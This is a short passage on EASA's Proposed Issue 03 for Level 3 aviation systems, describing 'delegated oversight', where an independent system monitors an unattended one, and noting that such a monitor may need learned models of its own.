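For Level 3 systems, which may have no human watching them, Proposed Issue 03 includes what the blog post calls delegated oversight, in which an independent system would monitor them instead. A short program can monitor a property such as distance from a centre line. If the independent system has to detect anything odd that a good pilot would notice, it will probably contain learned models too, and EASA will need evidence about those models.
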